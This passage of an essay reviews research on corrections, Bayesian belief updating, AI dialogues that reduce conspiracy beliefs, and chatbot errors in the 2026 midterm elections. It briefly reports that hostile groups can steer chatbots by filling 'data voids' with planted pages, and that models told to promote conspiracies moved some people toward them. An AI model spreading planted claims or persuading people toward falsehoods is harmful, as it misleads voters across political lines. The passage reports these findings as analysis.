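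Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, give very different estimates of how much corrections change beliefs. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 treatments tested on 6,878 people and estimated a standardized effect between 1.14 and 1.33. *Fact-Checking* (Walter and colleagues, 2020) covered only political fact-checks, with 30 effects and 20,963 participants, and estimated 0.29. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.14 means that about 87 percent of corrected people believe the claim less than the average uncorrected person does, compared with about 61 percent for an effect of 0.29.

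Much of the difference probably comes from what participants believed beforehand. In the experiments that Chan and colleagues combined, presenting the false information had a very large effect, between 2.41 and 3.08. People can only move that far towards a claim if they hardly believed it before, so many of the corrections were undoing something the experimenter had just taught. A political claim that has circulated for years is harder to correct. Walter and colleagues also found weaker effects for fact-checks that covered campaign statements, refuted only part of a claim, or used a "truth scale" (a graded verdict like PolitiFact's). For politics, 0.29 is therefore the better guide, and the effect for campaign claims should be somewhat smaller.

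The psychologist Joe Simmons warns against trusting such averages at all. His *Meaningless Means #4* (2025) examined a 2023 meta-analysis which reported that attempts to correct false claims about science were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11. That average combined how far a correction reduced belief, counted as positive, with how much false belief remained afterwards, counted as negative. Simmons compares this to a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five. Counting the five pounds lost as positive and the five not lost as negative gives an average of zero, although the diet half worked. When he separated the two quantities, the effect was 0.48 for corrections and −0.39 for remaining false belief. He advises readers not to cite even these numbers, because the experiments behind them differ too much.

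The individual experiments agree on the general picture, which the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* summarizes. Debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and it works best with a detailed explanation of why the claim is wrong. Chatbots are well suited to giving such explanations. But a correction that reduces false beliefs on average may still leave two political camps as far apart as before.

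### Why everyone can move while the gap stays the same

Parallel updating may be the rule for persuasion in general, as Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*. In an example he gave Yale Alumni Magazine, evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate makes both supporters and opponents of the policy somewhat more favourable to it, but they still disagree afterwards.

Whether a correction narrows the gap between parties can depend on whether it lowers beliefs by a fixed number of points or in proportion to where they started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans' average belief in a false claim is 60 on a 100-point scale and Democrats' is 30. A fact-check that lowers both by 10.5 points leaves them at 49.5 and 19.5, still 30 points apart. If it instead lowers each by a fifth, Republicans fall to 48 and Democrats to 24, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. The average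 drop across the two parties is 10.5 points in the first case and 9 in the second, so readers could hardly tell the cases apart from that average alone.

It is also not obvious how the gap should change if both sides treat the evidence equally. If the scale is read as a probability, a belief of 60 means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. By the rules of probability, evidence that is twice as likely to turn up when a claim is false as when it is true should halve anyone's odds. The person at 60 would then move to about 43 and the person at 30 to about 18, which narrows the gap from 30 points to about 25.

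| How beliefs change | Side starting at 60 | Side starting at 30 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Each side falls by 10.5 points | 49.5 | 19.5 | 30 |
| Each side falls by a fifth | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Each side's odds halve | 42.9 | 17.6 | 25.2 |

The same rule can widen the gap when one side starts out almost certain. If one side is 95 percent sure of a claim and the other is 60 percent sure, halving the odds takes them to 90.5 and 42.9 percent, and the gap grows from 35 points to nearly 48. This happens even if neither side is stubborn or biased, because people close to certainty need far more evidence to move by the same number of points. A convincing verdict could therefore push the two sides apart for a while on the claims that one side holds most firmly.

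### How the two parties moved

In the control group of the study by Coppock and colleagues, Republicans believed more strongly than Democrats in every claim that flattered the Republican Party or damaged the Democratic Party. The fact-checks of these claims moved both parties' beliefs by about the same amount, so the gap between them stayed roughly the same.

Corrections of claims congenial to Democrats moved Democrats substantially further than Republicans. Theories of biased reasoning predict the reverse, because these corrections were unwelcome to Democrats. The larger shift among Democrats could narrow the gap between the parties on claims that Democrats had believed more than Republicans did, but there were only two of these. Where the parties started level, it would open a gap, with Republicans holding the less accurate beliefs. The samples were not representative, so the starting levels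 are a rough guide.

The researchers offer two explanations for the parties' different responses. Republicans may have seen the claims that suited them more often before the experiment than Democrats had seen theirs, which would make those beliefs harder to change. PolitiFact's fact-checks of claims that suited Republicans averaged 138,971 page views in eight weeks, compared with 45,123 for fact-checks of claims that suited Democrats. Or Democrats may have had a higher opinion of PolitiFact than Republicans did. An AI fact arbiter would also face the problem of repeated exposure, but it might start with a different reputation.

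The experiment on COVID-19 did narrow the gap, but only briefly. In the United States, people who approved of Trump believed the false claims much more than people who disapproved of him, and their belief fell by more points right after they read the fact-checks. Relative to its starting level, however, their belief fell less, by 17 and 28 percent in the two surveys with fact-checks, compared with 32 and 41 percent among disapprovers. The effects had gone by the next survey.

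In their 2014 campaign experiment, Nyhan and Reifler expected people to learn facts that suited their party more readily, but found no significant difference overall. Democrats gained 28 percentage points on facts that were awkward for their side and 15 on facts that suited it, while Republicans gained 11 on awkward facts and 18 on welcome ones. On these figures, the fact-checks would have narrowed the gap between parties on facts that favour Republicans and slightly widened it on facts that favour Democrats. This comparison deserves little weight by itself, because the researchers had not planned it and the party figures are hard to reconcile with the smaller overall gains of 11 points for awkward facts and 6 for welcome ones. However, the 2020 experiments also found that Democrats responded strongly to corrections they would not have liked.

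In Britain, the effect of a correction could depend on its source. A claim about migrants and the health service appealed most to people who had voted to leave the European Union. Horvath and colleagues found that Leave voters accepted a fact-check of it as readily as others when it came from an independent organisation or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*, but were unlikely to change their minds when the researchers attributed the same text to the left-leaning *Guardian*. A correction that persuades other voters but not Leave voters widens the gap in belief between them.

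Partisan bias tends to persist even when both sides accept a correction. In two British experiments described in *Would I lie to you?*, fact-checks lowered belief in politicians' false statements and raised belief in their true ones, but participants still believed statements more when the politician came from the party they supported. Annie Duke, who worked on an American preprint on the same question, writes in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that corrections usually work but are not strong enough to overcome tribalism. According to the preprint's title, people are more likely to dig in when the fact-checker belongs to the other party, which may be another exception to the general finding that corrections do not backfire.

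### How much of the gap is real

All these experiments take survey answers at face value, but some people may not believe what they tell a pollster. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, distinguish two ways this can inflate the factual gap between parties. In partisan cheerleading, someone knows the right answer but gives a wrong one to show support for their party. In partisan guessing, someone doesn't know the answer and picks one that suits their side. For example, a Republican who has never seen the unemployment figures may say that unemployment rose under Joe Biden because they think Democrats mismanage the economy.

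Researchers try to separate such answers from real beliefs by paying people for each correct answer, which gives those who know the truth a reason to report it. Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles, covering 242 survey questions, in which researchers had used payments or other methods to discourage partisan answers. According to *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, these treatments removed about a quarter of the measured gap between parties. A gap of 30 points in an ordinary survey would shrink to about 22.

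Paying people for accurate answers narrows the partisan gap much more on some subjects than on others. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, studied Americans' inflation expectations before and after the 2024 presidential election. Among participants who received a flat fee, Democrats and Republicans differed widely, and the difference reversed when the presidency changed parties. Paying for accuracy reduced the difference by about 70 percent. Partisan ratings of the economy also reversed after that election, but Graham attributes this to a real difference in judgement rather than exaggeration, PsyPost reports. In a July 2020 experiment, payment hardly changed Americans' answers about COVID-19. When researchers paid people to judge political headlines accurately, partisan bias fell by about 30 percent, mainly because participants accepted more true news that favoured the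 other party.

A smaller partisan gap under payment does not prove that people had been lying. Money also gives them a reason to think harder, so someone who would have guessed along party lines may try to remember the figures. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let participants search for information before answering, which is close to what a fact arbiter would offer. They found that cheerleading does inflate partisan divides, but Shen and colleagues cite their work among the studies that question whether it explains a large part of those divides. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, also doubt that partisans mostly know the truth and only pretend otherwise.

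Evidence from Shen and colleagues suggests that guessing accounts for part of the gap between parties on factual questions. In 2017 they asked 1,253 people nine questions on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace and global warming. When the questions followed the style common in commercial polls, with no "don't know" option and nothing to discourage guessing, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the right answer suited their party. The difference fell to 21 or 22 points when the researchers allowed "don't know" and asked people not to guess. It fell by a further half when they counted only correct answers that people were confident about, though some of that last drop is inevitable because a stricter standard lowers everybody's score. The researchers also conclude that partisans know less about politics than polls suggest.

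A plain answer with a source from an AI fact arbiter may be enough to correct people who guess along party lines, because they have no firm belief to give up, but they have to care enough to ask. People who knowingly give a wrong answer to support their party don't need correcting. The people who are confident and wrong are a smaller group than ordinary polls imply, but they include those who are hardest to persuade.

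Insincere answers can also distort experiments on corrections. If participants privately accept a fact-check but keep giving their party's answer, the correction looks weaker than it was and the gap between parties looks wider. Other participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, which would make the correction look stronger. Paying for accurate answers after a correction would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't change how participants behave afterwards. Someone who knows a claim is false and still repeats it in a survey may well repeat it to friends, who could believe it.

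## How corrections by AI differ from corrections by people

In almost all of those experiments, a journalist or researcher wrote the correction in advance, and everyone who saw it read the same text. A prewritten correction can address only the doubts its writer thought of. Someone who believes that NASA faked the Moon landings because the flag seemed to wave gets little from an article about the shadows in the photographs. A chatbot can explain that the flag hung from a horizontal rod along its top edge and then respond to whatever the person raises next.

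An AI can also correct claims within seconds, including claims that no journalist has examined. A professional fact-checker may need several hours or even days for a single claim, according to *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026). No human debunker knows the evidence on every theory a stranger might bring up. Language models come much closer, because they were trained on a large part of what people have written about these theories.

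### The first conspiracy dialogues

Many psychologists doubted that evidence could do much against conspiracy theories. On the leading accounts, people hold these beliefs because they meet a psychological need, so counterevidence misses the point. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too weak and too general. Their procedure, which later experiments copied, has four steps:

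1. The participant names a conspiracy theory they find credible and explains why. They then describe the evidence, events or personal experiences that led them to it.
2. A language model condenses this into one statement, and the participant rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyse only people who described a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more.
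3. The participant discusses the theory with a model that has read their reasons and has instructions to change their mind. The model replies three times. A comparison group chats with it about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.
4. The participant rates the same statement again straight afterwards, and the researchers contact them again later, the last time after two months.

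In the 2024 experiments, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, for example from 80 to 64. The reduction had not shrunk two months later, whereas the effect of PolitiFact's articles in the 2020 experiments had halved after just over two weeks. Belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed also fell.

The dialogues' standardized effects were 0.79 and 1.15, far above the 0.29 that Walter and colleagues estimated for political fact-checks, but this comparison overstates the dialogues' advantage. All participants in the dialogues started in the upper half of the scale, so the standard deviation of their starting answers was small. In a 2026 repetition, a 13-point difference between the treated and untreated groups gave a d of 0.88 because the standard deviation was only about 15. With a standard deviation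 of 25, which a broader sample might show, the same difference would give a d of about 0.5.

Measured in points, the dialogues' effect looks closer to the 10.5-point effect of ordinary fact-checks. The result is still more impressive, because the dialogues reduced people's belief in theories they already held rather than in claims they had just read.

### Which parts of the dialogue do the work

A chatbot's reply differs from a newspaper fact-check in many ways at once, including length, politeness, apparent neutrality and use of the person's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 American believers.

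| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed from the standard one by more than chance would explain. In that version, the model told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings, for example by asking people who doubted the official account of September 11 to think of the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Two further versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and the result was nearly the same, so it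 does not seem to depend on how the questions were asked.

The experiment was too small to rule out minor contributions from the other features. It could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points from the standard dialogue, which is more than half of the whole effect. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and logical argument, so it is not yet known which of them matters most.

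A second experiment tested the newer GPT-5.2 with 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue, 11.8 points after a single message that the model wrote in reply to the person's reasons, and 1.4 points in the comparison group. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The back-and-forth may help somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from the first reply.

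Whether the speaker is a machine also seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of conversation on 955 people and found that it worked about as well when people thought the AI was a human expert. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs modestly more, by 2.1 points for each extra point on a seven-point trust scale, but those whose trust was well below average still changed theirs by almost 11 points.

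In these results, the AI's advantage comes from the evidence it supplies. The researchers say that a person with the same facts, and the patience to apply them to one stranger's reasons, might do equally well.

In the second experiment, 23 percent of participants who started above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the dialogue, compared with 1.5 percent in the comparison group. That is a lot for beliefs reputed to be hard to change. But about three-quarters still thought their theory more likely true than false, or had only come down to "uncertain", after an expert-level rebuttal of their own arguments.

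### When the facts are still coming in

Old conspiracy theories are easier for a language model to rebut because people have spent decades collecting the evidence against them. A fact arbiter would often have to rule within days, as Grok did on the Minneapolis shooting. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could reduce belief in theories about recent events. They began one experiment three days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and another six days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who held a conspiracy theory about the event discussed it with a model, read a fixed list of the known facts, or had an unrelated conversation.

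In both experiments, the dialogue lowered belief by about seven points compared with the unrelated conversation, roughly half the reduction GPT-5.2 achieved with theories people chose themselves. It also lowered belief more than the fixed list did, by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 after Kirk's death, even though little was known about either gunman. After the Trump shooting, the model had few facts to offer, so it relied more on urging caution, asking questions and pointing people to credible sources. This complicates the finding that facts account for nearly all of the effect, because even when nobody has the facts, a model can still point out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot.

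The later effects were mixed. When a gunman turned up on Trump's property two months later, people who had taken part in the first dialogue were less likely to think the truth about that incident would stay hidden. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death, about a shooting at a Michigan church, showed no difference, although belief in general conspiracy theories was about three points lower.

For polarization, the comparison between the parties matters most. Republicans in these experiments believed the theories more strongly than Democrats, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how far the two parties moved. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, Republicans moved an estimated 4.5 points less than Democrats, but the uncertainty range included no difference. The AI dialogues therefore look like another case of parallel updating, with larger changes in belief.

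A correction that moves believers in both parties equally can still narrow the gap between the parties if one party has more believers, but not by much. A week after the Trump shooting, 12 percent of Americans believed that Democratic operatives had planned it. If each of them had moved by seven points, the national average would have fallen by less than one point. Even if all of them had belonged to one party that made up half the population, the gap would have narrowed by less than two points.

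### Whether people learn to judge new claims

Getting good corrections on demand may not make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. In each of three phases over a month, participants discussed some items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and then judged new ones without it. The chatbot searched the web and argued for up to nine rounds whenever it disagreed with them.

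Participants' judgements improved by 21 percent with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items without it in the fourth week, they did 15.3 percent worse than at the start, and the decline was clearest for fakes. The study is small, and each person judged only four new items per phase. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether their judgement would have declined anyway, perhaps from boredom. The results are weak evidence that AI help erodes people's skill, and they give no sign that it builds skill.

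The researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and discarded the six it got wrong. Participants therefore argued with it only about items it had gotten right, whereas people who consult a chatbot in everyday life sometimes get wrong answers.

### When the AI is wrong or unsure

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested AI fact-checks without correcting the AI's mistakes. They showed Americans true and false political headlines, some with verdicts from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The model correctly labelled 90 percent of the false headlines but was much less reliable on the true ones. On average, its verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

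Two kinds of harm did not show up in the averages. People moved towards the model's verdict even when it was wrong, so they believed a true headline less when the model labelled it false. When the model said it was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more, presumably because they took "unsure" to mean that it might be partly true. That model and its error rate are long out of date, but people would probably still react this way.

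Dialogues with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories when the model is told to promote them, although very large shifts are rarer in this case. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 7 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued for the theory, compared with 16 percent when it argued against it.

People can also discount a correct verdict. Amaddio and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an invented claim that would please supporters of gun control, that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. Participants then read a correction, attributed to an AI fact-checker, saying that gun ownership had not changed and so could not explain the fall in crime. Among the 302 people in the first study, those who were more liberal and more in favour of gun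 control still believed the claim more strongly than others did after the correction. Participants had expected such a checker to be right about 70 percent of the time on average, so they may have decided that this was one of its mistakes.

The second study, with 1,072 people, varied that expectation. The researchers told a random half that the checker was 67 percent accurate and the other half that it was 97 percent accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the false claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale and weakened the link between people's politics and their belief in it by about a third.

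Amaddio and colleagues conclude that prior beliefs limit what automated corrections can do, but their design supports only part of that conclusion. Every participant saw the correction, so we can't know how strongly supporters of gun control would have believed the claim without it. Their belief may have started higher and fallen as much as everyone else's. The evidence for the effect of the accuracy figure is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. It suggests that people find it easier to keep believing a claim they like when they know the checker is fallible. The correction was also a short fixed text with an AI label, so participants could not ask how the checker knew, as they could with a chatbot.

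### How often current chatbots are wrong

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims in the first conspiracy dialogues as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But those conversations were mostly about subjects with a great deal of reliable text available. Accuracy is harder to achieve during a live election, because the facts are recent, local and liable to change.

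The largest test of this kind ran during the 2026 American midterms. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers that her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, collected from seven AI services using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and in 5.9 percent the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

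Accuracy varied more between services than between questions. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. NPR's report on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), includes Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results from the ordinary web version.

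Other tests from 2026 found higher error rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent. These figures are not evidence of a trend, since a long voter guide has many more chances for a mistake than an answer about a deadline.

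Some of these errors have a simple remedy. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company connected ChatGPT in October 2026 to Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials. This works for registration deadlines because they have an official answer, but questions such as what a phone video shows or whether a tariff raised prices have none.

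The wording of a question can also change which sources a chatbot uses. When the nonprofit's questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of the sources that the chatbots cited, while local news rose to 31 percent and the share of partisan outlets also grew. Two voters who ask about the same candidate, one neutrally and one in the language of an attack advert, may therefore get answers based on different evidence, which weakens the hope that chatbots will tell everyone the same thing.

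### Why shared errors matter more than scattered ones

Human fact-checkers make mistakes too, but an AI with the same error rate would distribute its mistakes differently across people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every source is wrong on one question in ten. If a thousand people each consult a different source and the sources err independently, about a hundred people get a wrong answer to each question, and the other nine hundred can contradict them. If all thousand consult the same source, such as a single AI, they all get nine questions right and the tenth wrong. The total number of wrong answers is the same, but no one has the right answer to the tenth question and can object.

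Asking several chatbots helps only as far as their errors are independent. Suppose a person asks three chatbots each question, and each chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the chatbots err independently, the majority answer is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If half of each chatbot's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a shared bad source, the majority is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as a single chatbot.

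Shared errors can make polarization appear to improve. Suppose Republicans rate their belief in a false claim at 60 on a 100-point scale, Democrats rate theirs at 30, and an arbiter wrongly confirms the claim. If both groups accept the verdict and move to 80, the gap between them falls from 30 points to zero, but both are further from the truth. Scattered human errors are less likely to have this effect because some raise belief and others lower it, so they partly cancel out on average.

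Something close to this happened in October 2026, when a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating its data. Major poll aggregators had already included its numbers. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the AI answers the nonprofit had collected since July quoted a Wedgewood poll, across 15 of the 63 races it followed. All seven AI services had quoted the firm's polls. None had cited Wedgewood's own website, and most of the answers cited one or more of the same eight aggregators. Of the 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of those the nonprofit reviewed questioned the pollster.

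The 869 answers were fewer than one percent of the total, and people had made the mistake first. Human institutions can also share errors, as the three American television networks could when they relied on the same officials. But a newspaper that prints a bad poll can publish a correction its readers will see. A chatbot's wrong answer stays in a private conversation, where no rival or critic sees it and the person who received it has no reason to return to it.

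Copilot repeated the fake figures 298 times and Gemini 13 times. The services also use different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times* and Claude on Wikipedia. Error rates on voting questions also vary widely between services. Today's chatbots are therefore somewhere between independent sources and a single one, and nobody seems to have measured where. Their shared use of the web makes them less independent, because a model's training ends long before polling day and it has to search for anything recent.

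This dependence also helps anyone who wants to mislead people. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) refers to the institute's earlier research on "data voids", topics on which authoritative information is scarce, and on how hostile groups can steer chatbots by publishing material to fill them. Deceiving many separate newsrooms about an obscure local claim is difficult, and one sceptical reporter may be enough to expose the deception. With chatbots, a few planted pages could reach people on both sides of an argument, all of whom would believe they had checked the claim.

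## How trust in the arbiter decides what its verdicts do

A source that everyone consults brings their views closer together only if they trust it to a similar degree. If one side trusts it and the other does not, a single verdict can push their views further apart, even when everyone reasons correctly.

### How one verdict can divide two careful people

Suppose Anna thinks a claim is 70 percent likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 30 percent likely. They ask the same AI fact arbiter, which rules that the claim is false. How far each of them should move depends on how reliable they think the arbiter is. If p is a person's belief before the verdict and r is the share of such questions they think the arbiter gets right, Bayes' rule gives their belief afterwards as

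p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the claim is true and the arbiter got it wrong. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the claim is false and the arbiter got it right, which covers both ways the arbiter could have reached its verdict.

If Anna and Ben both think the arbiter is right 90 percent of the time, Anna moves to 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21, and Ben to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05. The gap between them falls from 0.40 to 0.16. But if Anna thinks the arbiter is no more accurate than a coin flip, she has no reason to update and stays at 0.70. Ben still falls to 0.05, and the gap grows to about 0.65, even though both have applied the rule correctly.

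| How often Anna thinks the arbiter is right | Anna after the verdict | Ben after the verdict (he trusts it 90%) | Gap (0.40 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

So the gap grows whenever Anna thinks the arbiter gets fewer than about three-quarters of such questions right, which is fairly mild distrust. In the last row, she thinks it is wrong more often than right, so she takes "false" as a sign that the claim is true. She shows a backfire effect without any motive to protect her beliefs.

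Real people probably follow the rule only loosely. Amaddio and colleagues gave their participants accuracy figures of 67 and 97 percent, and the choice of figure made a difference of only about half a point on a seven-point scale. By the rule, someone who starts at 0.7 should drop to 0.53 with the first figure and to 0.07 with the second. Participants may not have fully believed the figures.

People who distrust a political source usually suspect it of bias rather than random error, and bias has a different effect. A Democrat might think, for example, that an arbiter protects Republicans by labelling their false claims "false" only half the time, while labelling their true claims "false" 5 percent of the time. When this arbiter rules against a Republican, the Democrat should find the verdict very convincing, because it is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. When it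 rules in a Republican's favour, the Democrat's view should hardly change, because that verdict is less than twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A Democrat who regards Grok as Musk's mouthpiece therefore had a particularly good reason to believe it when it contradicted Musk about the Minneapolis video.

Such disagreements need not fade as evidence accumulates. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, proves that two people who see the same endless stream of evidence may never agree if they are even slightly uncertain about how it relates to the truth. A classic result in probability theory says they will eventually agree, however far apart they begin, if they interpret the evidence in the same way. In the model in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, by Matthew Gentzkow,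 Michael Wong and Allen Zhang, people learn which sources to trust by comparing them with their own observations. If those observations are slightly biased, people can end up trusting an unreliable source on their own side more than an accurate neutral one.

### What an AI label does

Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 70 percent of Republicans, and a far smaller share of Democrats, said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. People might initially trust an AI more than human fact-checkers if they do not associate it with either party.

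Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor tested this idea with science topics that have become political. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that attacked either Democrats or Republicans. They then read a fact-check refuting the post, attributed to either human scientists or an AI, and rated its credibility. Party loyalty affected the ratings less when the label named an AI. People were more willing to call the fact-check balanced and trustworthy even when it cleared the party they opposed. In *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, Moon and Kahlor (2025) attribute this to people seeing machines as impartial. But they measured how people judged a fact-check, and people can find a correction credible without changing their minds much, or find it biased and still change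 them.

Hegemann's own experiment, in September 2025, measured how 1,450 Republicans behaved on an imitation Facebook feed where they could like, share or comment on posts. In the posts, invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 misleading and five true. Each misleading post had an equal chance of carrying no label or a label attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

Without a label, participants engaged with 57.5 percent of the misleading posts. The AI label lowered this by 2.3 percentage points and the label from other users by 2.1. The label from fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. Hegemann had predicted that the AI label would do worst, partly because a 2020 study found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts. In her blog summary, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*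 (2025), she suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than the alternatives.

The advantage of AI over fact-checkers remained when she weighted the sample to match Republicans nationally, but the effects are small. Even the AI label reduced reactions to misleading posts by only about 4%. A like is also an ambiguous sign of belief, since someone may like a post to support Trump while knowing the statement is wrong.

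Other experiments suggest that an AI label makes little difference in either direction. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three online experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew that AI had been involved. Boissin and colleagues' dialogues about conspiracy theories also suggest that the label matters little.

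People who say they distrust a source usually still treat its verdicts as better than chance. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study, led by the marketing researcher Cameron Martel, of more than 14,000 Americans. Fact-checkers' warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25 percent overall and by more than 16 percent among people with little trust in fact-checkers, an effect roughly a third smaller. Anna at 50 percent is an extreme case, and many partisans who complain about an arbiter are probably closer to the middle rows of the table.

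### When people know which AI it is

Most of these experiments attributed the verdict to an unnamed AI, but outside the laboratory people ask a particular chatbot that has an owner and a reputation. The fullest evidence on this comes from X, where Renault, Mosleh and Rand (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026) collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users addressed to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Perplexity is an AI search service that, like Grok, replies publicly on X when someone tags it under a post. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. The news site Indicator reports that "is this true?" was the most common message users sent to Grok in its first six months of replying on X.

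On X, people who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. Both bots work the same way on X, so the difference cannot simply be due to the platform having more users from one party.

Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people were in earlier studies. The counts do not show why people asked. A Republican who tags Grok under another Republican's post may doubt it or may want confirmation to show critics, and some requests are jokes. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 such requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and classified 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

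Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would get opposite verdicts. On the remaining third, the bots differed less sharply. Posts that somebody thought worth checking with both bots may be harder to judge than most.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better than the bot on X and were statistically indistinguishable from the humans. Wack and Warren report that a September 2026 revision of the paper counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts. In that version,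 the model Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

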